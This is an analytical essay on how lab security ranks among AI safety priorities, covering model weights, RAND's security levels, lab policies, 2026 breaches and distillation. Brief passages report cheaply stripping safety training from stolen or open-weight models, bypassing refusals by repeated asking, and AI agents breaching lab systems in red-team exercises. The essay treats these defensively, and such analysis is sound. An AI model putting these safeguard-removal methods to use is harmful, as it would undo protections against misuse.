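# How High Lab Security Should Rank Among AI Safety Priorities

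## What is lab security, and what does it mean to rank it?

Lab security is the protection of a frontier lab's AI models, research secrets and computer systems against theft and tampering by outsiders or the lab's own staff. Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since at least 2019, people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI have argued that some of their money, talent and political effort should go to lab security. A few now rank it above every other task in AI policy. Whether it belongs there depends on facts about labs and spies, and on what a person means by ranking one cause above another.

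### Weights

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program that uses billions of adjustable numbers to compute an output from an input. In training, thousands of chips adjust those numbers over weeks or months until the outputs are good. The finished numbers are the model weights, and they hold the model's abilities. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, describes a model in the 2024 essay series Situational Awareness as "just a large file of numbers on a server".

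Anyone who reaches such a file can copy it. Unlike a chip or a researcher, a copied file can be in two places at once, and the owner, who still has the original, may not notice the theft. The copy is also worth far more than it costs to use, because the thief pays to run the model but not to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US policy research organization RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a large language model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

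The thief still needs enough chips to run the model, people who know how to deploy it, and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which a skilled team might infer from the weights. In the podcast interview *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, who led the RAND work, called these requirements "fairly small potatoes" compared with the cost of producing the weights. The size of frontier models helps the defender a little, because moving terabytes of data out of a building is easier to spot than moving a document.

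There are two ways to acquire a model's abilities without a break-in. One is to download an open-weight model. Its developer has published the weights for anyone to download, so guarding any particular copy is pointless. The other is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. This doesn't require access to the stronger model's weights, so even keeping them perfectly secure would not prevent it.

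### Theft, tampering and leaks

An attacker can tamper with a model without stealing anything, by altering the weights, training data or surrounding code so that the lab's own model behaves differently. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* warns that poisoned weights can make a system's output wrong or even dangerous. A tampered coding model might, for example, write sound programs for every customer but one. In *Why Security Comes First*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives theft and tampering equal emphasis. He defines a technology as secure if nobody can steal it or tamper with it, and safe if it causes no accidents, though he admits that this simplifies. RAND's 2024 study, on which most of the debate relies, is narrower. It covers the theft, copying and mimicry of weights but not sabotage, although many of the measures it recommends would also hinder a saboteur.

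Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how behind a model, including ways to design and train it, improve it after the main training run, and run it efficiently. They are very valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study that extends the earlier work on weights, reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. That is almost a threefold gain in efficiency each year from better methods alone.

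Such knowledge is much harder to protect than a file. It is spread across code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories, and some of the most valuable ideas are short enough to explain in a conversation. Stolen weights give a thief a working model immediately, but later models will overtake it. A stolen insight, however, improves every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had learned of it before publication would have had no product to deploy, but would have gained an advantage in each later generation of models.

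Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the theft of GPT-4's weights would matter little, but that the methods for building far stronger systems were already being developed inside the labs and leaking out. On that view, a lab has to protect its insights years before it has to protect its weights to the same standard. Donors who fund "lab security" may therefore be paying for different things, such as locked-down servers or background checks and rules about who may talk to whom.

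### RAND's five levels

Calling a lab's security "good" means little without saying which attackers it should stop. In 2024, RAND proposed five security levels, each defined by the attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Individual professional hackers; capable groups making a moderate effort |
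| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Leading cyber powers in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, in operations the top states can run over 100 times a year |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations to which such a state gives its best people and tools |

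A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its attackers, or most of their attempts, but SL5 is defined more cautiously, as a system that someone could plausibly claim can do so. To build the scale, RAND's team interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and the AI companies. It sorted attackers into five classes by their resources and listed 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways someone might get at the weights. Experts then judged how feasible each vector was for each class, and the team assigned protective measures to the level at which the threat first becomes real.

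The effort required rises steeply with each level. RAND's checklists, for example, call for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024, RAND judged that no lab could yet reach SL5 because some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

SL3 is the first level to cover insider threats, and Nevo uses arithmetic to show why they are so hard to deal with. Suppose a chief executive has 50 employees with full access to the weights and is 98 percent sure of each one. If their loyalties are independent, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, a little over a third. A leak is then more likely than not, and few executives know 50 people well enough to be that sure of them.

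The levels are an imprecise measure. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but they disagreed deeply about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would suffice against anyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The scale also doesn't specify which models need which level. RAND noted a lively debate over how much security different models need, if any, and left that decision to others. The vocabulary has still caught on. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, now hosts a group devoted to the highest level, which *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as security able to withstand the most capable states.

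### How security joined the safety agenda

The first widely read case for security within the AI safety community was about careers. *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (Zabel and Muehlhauser 2019) concluded that people already worried about global catastrophic risks (GCRs) should consider training in information security. Claire Zabel and Luke Muehlhauser worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on these risks. The foundation had been looking since February 2018 for a full-time security expert to help its grantees and had found nobody. Good candidates could choose among jobs paying six or seven figures.

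Zabel and Muehlhauser argued that theft makes it more likely that a malicious or careless group will be the first to deploy very powerful AI, and that it intensifies races in which nobody takes time for safety checks. A footnote adds that a project with a comfortable lead over the next developer or country will be more willing to spend that lead on testing if its managers trust that no one will steal the technology meanwhile. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that the field could use 3 to 15 security specialists at the time, that it would more likely than not need over 25 within ten years, and that a need for more than 75 was plausible.

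The May 2022 follow-up, *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, widened the appeal from job seekers to the whole alignment and governance community. Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic, wrote it with Lennart Heim, who worked on AI governance. They stressed how much there was to defend. The GPT-3 paper had 31 authors, each with a laptop and some access to the models, and the Linux kernel, one component among many, has over 20 million lines of code. They also noted that even the Manhattan Project had failed to keep its secrets. They wanted labs to start on security early because it is hard to add to a finished system.

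In April 2023, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that steers people toward work with large social benefits, published *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths*. RAND's interim report followed later that year, and VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* brought the report's count of roughly 40 attack vectors to a wider readership. Labs had meanwhile begun to publish policies that tied a model's abilities to the precautions it required, but according to RAND these policies lacked concrete plans for security. RAND's final report, published in May 2024, was partly an attempt to supply the missing detail.

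Aschenbrenner's essays appeared weeks later. Earlier authors had written about catastrophic risk in general, but Aschenbrenner focused on China, and especially on a scenario in which a rival state steals a model capable of automated AI research, where AI systems do most of the work of building better AI systems. He wrote that fixing security was "maybe even the single most important thing we need to do today". In an essay written shortly before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Brundage ranked security first, arguing that other safeguards depend on it, that companies have too little reason to pay for it and that the physical parts take years to build. The essay's subtitle calls security the highest AI policy priority, although its opening paragraph calls it one of Brundage's "top few".

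### Importance, neglectedness, tractability

Zabel and Muehlhauser were ranking options for people choosing a career, while Brundage was ranking what a new government should focus on. Someone could accept both pieces of advice and still give all their spare money to alignment research.

Much of the safety community compares causes using a framework that Open Philanthropy devised. Effective Altruism Concepts' *Importance, neglectedness, tractability* defines its three criteria. Importance is how much better the world would be if someone solved the whole problem. Tractability is how solvable the problem is. Neglectedness is how little others spend on it compared with what it warrants. Spending can differ greatly between causes. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* contrasts about $300 billion a year for global health with under $100 million for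 work against factory farming.

In its quantitative form the framework is a product of three ratios:

good done per extra dollar = (good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share of problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources) × (percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The ratios stand for importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Multiplying them cancels the middle terms and leaves marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or effort. In an invented example, solving one problem would be worth 1,000 units of good, and the world spends $1 billion a year on it. Solving a second would be worth 100 units, and the world spends $10 million a year on it. For both, a 1 percent rise in spending solves 0.1 percent of the problem. Another million dollars then yields 0.1 units of good on the first problem and 1 unit on the second, so it does ten times as much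 good on the smaller problem.

The theft of a very powerful model might be a disaster, but the next dollar donated to lab security might still achieve little, because labs already spend their own money guarding valuable property and a foundation cannot rebuild a company's data center. However, there may also be an externality, a cost that falls on people other than the one whose decision causes it. A lab that budgets only for its own losses will spend less on security than would be best for the public, so security can be neglected even at a lab with a large security department.

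Lab security competes for resources with alignment research, evaluations and governance. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and bad behavior. People in governance work on the laws, company commitments and treaties that set the terms for building or using advanced AI. These fields overlap, since a security engineer inside a lab may also press for more work on accidents. According to the multiplier argument, security also multiplies the value of other safety measures, because theft can undo them. If that is right, treating the four as separate items understates the value of security.

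The framework is limited because it rates problems, while money goes to solutions. In *Evaluation frameworks*, Dickens (2016) recommends it for a first rough look at a cause, but prefers a direct estimate of marginal impact once there is a specific project to evaluate. "Lab security" covers lobbying for a legal standard, designing tamper-resistant hardware and training engineers, and there is no reason to expect a dollar to do equal good in each.

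The marginal value of security work also changes as people respond to it. In 2019 Open Philanthropy could not fill a single security position. Some years later the forum post *We need non-cybersecurity people*, by a mentor who advises community members on technical careers, described a series of people asking how to retrain in cybersecurity. The mentor replied that too many such specialists would not be ideal either, and that the field also needed people who build and run ordinary infrastructure.

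## How well protected are the leading labs today?

OpenAI and Anthropic can probably keep their model weights away from criminals, but not from the intelligence service of a major power. On December 4, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews had placed both companies at or just below SL3, the level that should stop cybercrime syndicates and disloyal employees. Anthropic disputes part of that account, but has written that its defenses do not cover the most capable state attackers.

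### The December 2026 reviews

*OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not independently verify the newspaper's story. The rating covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, so it doesn't show how secure Google DeepMind is.

Two former officials criticized the labs' security on the record. Brianna Rosen, who served on the White House National Security Council and has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's security practices, said the companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and well below what it takes to hold off China. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the labs' spending on security does not match their warnings about their own models and that the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen recommends cutting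 systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive information (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). These measures could slow the development of new models, which is one reason companies stop short of them.

A lab at SL3 is exposed to the routine operations of leading cyber powers, as well as to the rare, top-priority ones that also threaten a lab at SL4.

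Anthropic objected that RAND did the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a fair point, because a rating depends on details that outsiders cannot see, such as whether a rule about access to weights applies on every machine. But the missing access could have biased the result in either direction, since RAND may have overlooked defenses that Anthropic keeps secret or holes that Anthropic has not found. The objection also matters more for whether Anthropic is at SL3 or slightly below it than for whether it could stop a determined state. On that second question, Anthropic's published position is much the same as Rosen's.

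### What the companies promise

That position is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which came out in August and covers February to July. Anthropic calls its current protections ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) summarizes the report's appendix on weights. ASL-3 should stop criminal hacking groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. Its scope excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days. Zero-days are software flaws that the maker doesn't yet know about, and an attacker may chain several together to get from one system to the next. Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop state attackers of this kind.

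The exclusion does not cover every government hacker. ASL-3 could still apply to one who relies on known flaws and stolen passwords. On insiders, the standard is weaker than its name suggests. RAND's SL3 covers insider threats, but Anthropic's ASL-3 leaves out the sophisticated ones, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. This gap fits Rosen's verdict and does not depend on what RAND could see. The excluded insiders may also include people who have never worked for Anthropic, such as staff at the cloud companies whose machines run its models.

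Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties precautions to a model's abilities, once counted the company's own employees among the attackers that ASL-3 had to stop. In May 2025, days before releasing Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from that group.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights. Two people must approve access to them. Limits on outgoing bandwidth make it slow to copy very large files out of the company's systems. Machines run only approved programs, and privileged cloud users must prove their identity again every hour. These are substantial measures, but Anthropic redacted its caveats to six of the ten and did not indicate which six. An outside reader therefore cannot tell whether, for example, the two-person rule has exceptions.

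Anthropic also gives three reasons why protecting weights may become harder. New computing capacity keeps coming online at providers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defenses, so attackers who use them become more capable. Finally, Anthropic is closing the other routes to its models' abilities, through stricter checks on customers and defenses against distillation, which makes stealing the weights more attractive.

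OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. According to the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the framework is an exception among the industry's safety policies because it allows for the possibility that models used only inside the company need more security than those sold to the public. A lab's staff often work with a new model before customers do, so the most valuable weights may belong to a model the public has never seen. The essay proposes that internal models be protected at least well enough to defeat the attackers RAND assigns to SL4, which is a much stronger commitment than accepting that extra security may be necessary.

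Google DeepMind has tied its security recommendations to RAND's scale. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help to biological or cyber attackers, SL3 for models that substantially speed up AI research, and SL4 for models that could fully automate it. DeepMind offered these as minimums for the whole field. To meet them, both OpenAI and Anthropic would need to improve their security before they had a model capable of automated AI research. Faisal notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has already warned about progress toward AI systems that improve themselves.

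OpenAI has reportedly hired from the CIA (Constantin, 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*). The think tank CNAS (2026) says US developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights, through programs against insider threats as well as ordinary cybersecurity. A lab can invest heavily and still get a low rating, because the scale measures which attackers it can stop.

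### Break-ins and leaks

Several incidents in 2026 show the labs' weaknesses more concretely. In July, the security startup Hacktron took control of two OpenAI employee accounts (Harjas, 2026, *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*). Tom's Hardware reported that Hacktron used Claude tools, reached OpenAI's internal codebase and submitted a harmless pull request (a proposed code change) to prove it had access.

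A company's code can contain algorithmic insights, so an intruder who can read it may gain something valuable without accessing the weights. The pull request also suggests a risk of tampering, because someone who can propose changes from an employee's account could try to insert a harmful one. Other engineers or automated checks might catch the change before it took effect.

In October, researchers at another startup, Cathedral, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) reported that the agents reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations with its models. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and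 breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

Harjas concludes from such cases that a state could easily steal the labs' secrets. That is a reasonable inference for business records and internal messages, because a state has more time and money than a startup and would not stop once it had proved its point. The inference is weaker for weights, because a lab can keep them on a separate network from its payroll software, with different rules for each. Anthropic lists network segmentation among its controls, and neither startup is known to have tested those inner defenses. A state could still start by using an employee's account or internal messages to learn who has access to the weights and which systems hold them.

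Authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on October 9 for allegedly hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. *OpenAI employee arrested...* (TechSpot, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its weights. If the accusation is true, the target was conversations rather than weights, and limits on outgoing bandwidth can't protect those.

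An earlier incident at Anthropic shows how long improper access can go unnoticed. Some contractors at data-labeling vendors, outside firms that help produce training data, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. They obtained an API key, a code that lets software use a model remotely. The key let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. The access path stayed open for several weeks, and Mythos Preview was reachable for about two of them. Anthropic found out in April 2026 through an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It then contained the problem within 90 minutes. The contractors never reached the model weights.

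Anthropic's August report describes a similar gap in monitoring on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An AI agent there deleted many other people's jobs, apparently by mistake. No automated system was monitoring the agent or the employee who had started the task. Anthropic learned of the problem only because the jobs had disappeared, whereas copying a file would have left nothing missing.

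### The record of confirmed theft

As of December 2025, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a frontier model's weights, and none of the 2026 incidents above changes that. Weights have leaked by other means. In March 2023, Meta's first LLaMA model appeared on the internet about a week after the company began sharing it with approved researchers, because Meta failed to control the copies it had handed out.

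Other AI secrets have been stolen. In January 2026, a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Starting in May 2022, Ding had copied hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers to a personal account. Google did not discover the copying until around the end of 2023.

Companies may also keep quiet about a theft they do detect. Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. OpenAI told its staff that April, but the public learned of the breach only in July 2024, from the *New York Times*. Executives had decided not to announce it because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They had not told the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual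 with no ties to a foreign government.

How reassuring is the lack of a known weight theft, then? It depends on how likely the public would be to hear of one. Let *p* be the probability that a theft has happened, as judged before looking at the public record, and let *k* be the chance that a theft would have become known by now. After seeing that no theft is known, the probability that one has happened is

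*p*(1 − *k*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *k*) + (1 − *p*)]

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 30 percent. The clean record lowers the probability to about 4 percent if nine in ten thefts would become known, but only to about 28 percent if one in ten would.

A theft by criminals is probably much more likely to become public than a theft by spies. Criminals make money from stolen weights by selling them or threatening to publish them, and either is likely to attract attention. An intelligence service can run the model in secret, and has good reason to, because a lab that discovered the theft would fix the vulnerability. The absence of reported thefts is therefore decent evidence that criminals have not taken a frontier model's weights, which fits a rating near SL3. It is weak evidence about states. A government would risk exposing itself if it launched a stolen model as a commercial product, but not if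 it used the model for hacking or to help its own researchers.

Even if no state has stolen any weights, the labs' defenses may not be the reason. States may have tried and failed, in which case the labs are more secure than the reviews suggest. But they may also have seen little need to try, since distillation, as CNAS points out, gets around the protections on weights. Anthropic now defends one model, Fable 5, against distillation by rewriting some of the text the model produces between steps of a task, which makes that text less useful for training a rival. Anthropic describes these defenses as "not yet highly robust". While distillation remains cheap, a government can gain much of what it wants without the risk and expense of an operation against the weights, so a lab can go years without a theft even if it couldn't prevent one.

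Labs' other secrets are also becoming more valuable. In the week of the *Financial Times* story, US officials revealed that AI companies had made discoveries that threaten some of the encryption protecting financial systems and government communications. The National Security Agency warned on December 2 of a "significant threat" and said that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decipher later. A spy who wanted those discoveries might need only the documents that describe them. RAND's ratings cover weights, so they do not measure how well the labs protect documents.

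## Does stealing a model undo every other safety measure?

Stealing a model undoes the safety measures that depend on the developer's control of it, such as monitoring how people use it, but other protections survive. The multiplier argument, the main reason for ranking lab security above other safety work, depends on the assumption that very little survives, which is more realistic for some thefts than for others.

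### The multiplier argument

Labs already have to plan for the possibility that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025, because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons.

The lab can set rules for its customers, monitor their requests and ban anyone who breaks them. It can release the model in stages, starting with a few trusted organizations, and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A government can require tests before release. These measures bind the developer but not a thief, who runs the copied weights on other computers. The lab can't see requests or ban anyone there, and the thief won't submit the model to a regulator.

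The lab has also trained the model to refuse dangerous requests. This training comes with the stolen weights, but a thief can easily remove it. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could misuse AI, removed the safety training from Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for a few hundred dollars. Jeffrey Ladish, who left Anthropic to run Palisade, described this work in a February 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*.

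Llama 2 was a weak model, but removing the safeguards from stronger ones doesn't cost much more. In a November report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put the price at a few thousand dollars of computing for the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai).

Open-weight models are a good guide to what a theft would do to safeguards, because anyone can already get their weights. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of two such models in 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards hardly hindered the testing. One model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

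If a theft cancels every safeguard, the expected value of each safeguard falls in proportion to the chance of theft. With a 50% chance of theft, even a perfect monitoring system is worth half as much as it would be with no risk of theft, and the same goes for refusal training, staged release and regulation. Reducing the chance of theft makes all of them more valuable.

Ladish also argued that most plans for aligning or controlling a powerful model require great caution from whoever runs it. OpenAI's plan at the time was to build AI systems about as capable as humans and have them do alignment research. The same systems could instead work on making AI more powerful. A group that feels enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow the slow, careful plan, so theft could lead to accidents as well as deliberate misuse.

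Brundage argues that security has to come before governance. "You can't govern a technology if it won't sit in one place," he writes, and a government that wants careful safety practices has to know which organizations to talk to. He accepts that giving everyone access to a technology is sometimes good, but wants society to have the option of protecting it. Securing a model's weights keeps both options open, because a lab can still publish them later but nobody can recall them after a leak.

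Brundage also has a practical reason for starting with security. AI systems may be able to do much of the later safety research, with each one helping to make its successor safer, but they can do less to speed up building secure chips and data centers or granting security clearances. This plan works only if the first system is reasonably safe, so some alignment research cannot wait. Brundage agrees that in practice people should work on security and alignment at the same time.

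### Putting the argument in numbers

A simple formula makes the argument's assumptions easier to see. It is only an illustration, since nobody has measured any of the terms:

P(good outcome) = *a*(1 − *t* × *h*)

Here *a* is the chance that the developer's own safety measures work, *t* is the chance of a theft, and *h* is the chance that a theft ruins an otherwise good outcome. Suppose *a* is 0.6 and *t* is 0.5. A donor can pay for security that halves *t* to 0.25, or for alignment research that raises *a* to 0.7.

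| | If *h* = 1 | If *h* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a good outcome at the start | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| Gain from halving *t* | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| Gain from raising *a* to 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

If theft is always ruinous (*h* = 1), security does three times as much good as alignment research. If it is ruinous three times in ten (*h* = 0.3), alignment research does nearly twice as much good. They do equal good at *h* = 0.5. This assumes that both projects cost the same. If halving the chance of theft cost more than three times as much as the alignment research, the research would do more good per dollar even at *h* = 1.

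Because the terms are multiplied, security also helps little if the developer's own measures are likely to fail. Suppose *a* is only 0.05, with *t* still 0.5 and *h* equal to 1. Halving *t* then adds 0.0125, while raising *a* by 0.1 adds 0.05. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to align a powerful model should favor alignment research, even if they are certain that a theft would be ruinous, because guarding the weights does not help if the lab's own copy causes the disaster. The exception is if better security also gives the leading lab more time for safety work, which would raise *a* as well.

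### One thief or many

An *h* close to 1 is most plausible if the weights spread to many people. Suppose each person with a copy independently has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. With 100 such people, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63 percent.

A state that steals a model has good reasons to keep it to itself. It wants the advantage for its own agencies and, like the victim, it doesn't want terrorists to have help making weapons. The danger is then what the state itself does with the model, such as hacking, developing weapons or rushing into automated AI research.

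Ladish's point about the kind of people who steal models is weaker for states than for criminals. Major powers routinely spy on each other, so a theft by one of them is weak evidence of how carefully it will use the model. A government that is behind may well cut corners, though.

Still, a model stolen by one state can spread further. Someone else may steal the state's copy, or the thief may pass it on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that someone who steals an algorithmic insight but lacks the means to use it could sell it to someone better equipped, and the same is true of weights. A state could also let its companies distill the stolen model, with no account bans to slow them down, and publish the results as open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee already regards releasing open-weight models as a deliberate Chinese strategy for making other countries dependent.

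For today's models, *h* is probably well below 1. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days. According to public reports that the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attack was a serious crime but nowhere near a global catastrophe. In 2024, Ladish expected that a state had already stolen weights or other important secrets from an AI company, but thought the models of the time were too weak for this to be catastrophic. The multiplier argument therefore applies mostly to future models.

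### What survives a theft

A thief can remove a model's refusals, but may have no reason to remove other parts of its alignment. The thief wants the model to obey, and so benefits from training that stops it from deceiving or working against its operator. If the developer has done this training well, the stolen copy is less likely to escape the thief's control. The protection may not last if the thief trains the model further, which is one of Ladish's fears. Published alignment methods could still help if the thief uses them. Alignment research can therefore prevent some accidents after a theft, but it does little against deliberate misuse.

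A developer can also remove a dangerous ability from the weights. Before publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, measured and deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). A thief might be able to train such a skill back in, but this is probably harder than removing refusals. A frontier lab that did the same would weaken its best model, including the copy its own staff use to find and fix flaws.

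Defenses outside the lab still work fully after a theft. Once a bank has fixed a flaw in its software, nobody can use that flaw against it, even with a stolen model. But such fixes take time. AISI describes the delay before open-weight models catch up as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models (those whose weights are private) can fix flaws before attackers have similar tools. Defenders lose this time if a thief takes a model soon after training. Lab security therefore also makes defensive work more valuable.

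Defenders already have little time. Software makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. The research group Epoch AI tested this on the Firefox browser with an open-weight model, GLM-5.3. Its *Open-weight models* reports that the model produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

People disagree about whether defenders can keep up. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, the company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Clem Delangue, who heads Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes publishing models with dangerous abilities, calls this overstated,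 since a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

A shortage of chips limits only some uses of a stolen model. Automated AI research would require very many copies working at once, and a thief with a tenth of the developer's chips could run only about a tenth as many. A single crime needs far less computing power. AISI estimates that one long attempt by GLM-5.2 at a simulated attack on a company network costs about $46. The model stalled about a third of the way through the attack's 32 steps, but a criminal group could afford a more capable model even if it cost a hundred times as much to run. Restrictions on chip exports therefore protect more against a rival state's research program than against terrorists or criminals.

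### What a thief could get without stealing

The damage from a theft also depends on how soon the thief could have obtained a similar model without stealing it. Suppose a rival could match a frontier model on its own in four months. If the world could cope with the rival having such a model, a theft may only bring forward something survivable, and *h* is low unless those four months are decisive. If the world couldn't cope, things would probably go badly even if better security prevented the theft. In both cases, security is worth less than it would be if theft were the only way to get the model.

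The easiest alternative to stealing a model is to download an open-weight one. Epoch AI, AISI and Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, have estimated how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed ones.

| Source | Date | What it compares | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability, since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
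| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Time to reach earlier frontier scores | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 days for Amazon Ergo |

A few months can make a considerable difference. The average gap in Epoch AI's general index was about as large as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But the best open-weight models sometimes come very close to the frontier. In October 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro at 55, when the best closed model had 58 and the next three had 53. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that no model with open or soon-to-be-open weights had ever scored so well against the frontier.

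There is no clear trend in how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from about three months in October 2025 to four in May 2026. In hacking, AISI found that the lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and had since shrunk. AISI also warned that open-weight models might not repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. By September, at least one open-weight model may have done so. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American frontier developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier.

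The lag may be longer than these figures suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that draws on 17 benchmarks, estimates it at 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune models to questions they have seen. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* estimates the lag at 6 to 18 months.

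The lag might also be longer without distillation. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), describes distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. It reports that they had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

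To get around bans on users in China, the companies sent requests through a gray market of intermediaries. They saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. Their software switched to another route whenever an American company blocked one. The agencies wrote that distillation made developing a frontier model much faster and cheaper. Moonshot, for example, used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the model Kimi K3.1 Pro is based on.

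Others give distillation less of the credit. In a remark that Just Security quotes, Dmitri Alperovitch, co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, called "theft via distillation" only part of the reason for China's rapid progress. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's success in early 2025 at least partly to algorithmic innovations, among which they include distillation.

Distillation is also an imperfect substitute for theft. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April 2026 memo that distillers cannot reproduce the full capabilities of American models, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). He also wrote that the resulting products appear comparable on select benchmarks, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The difference between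 public and private test results in the LessWrong post fits these claims.

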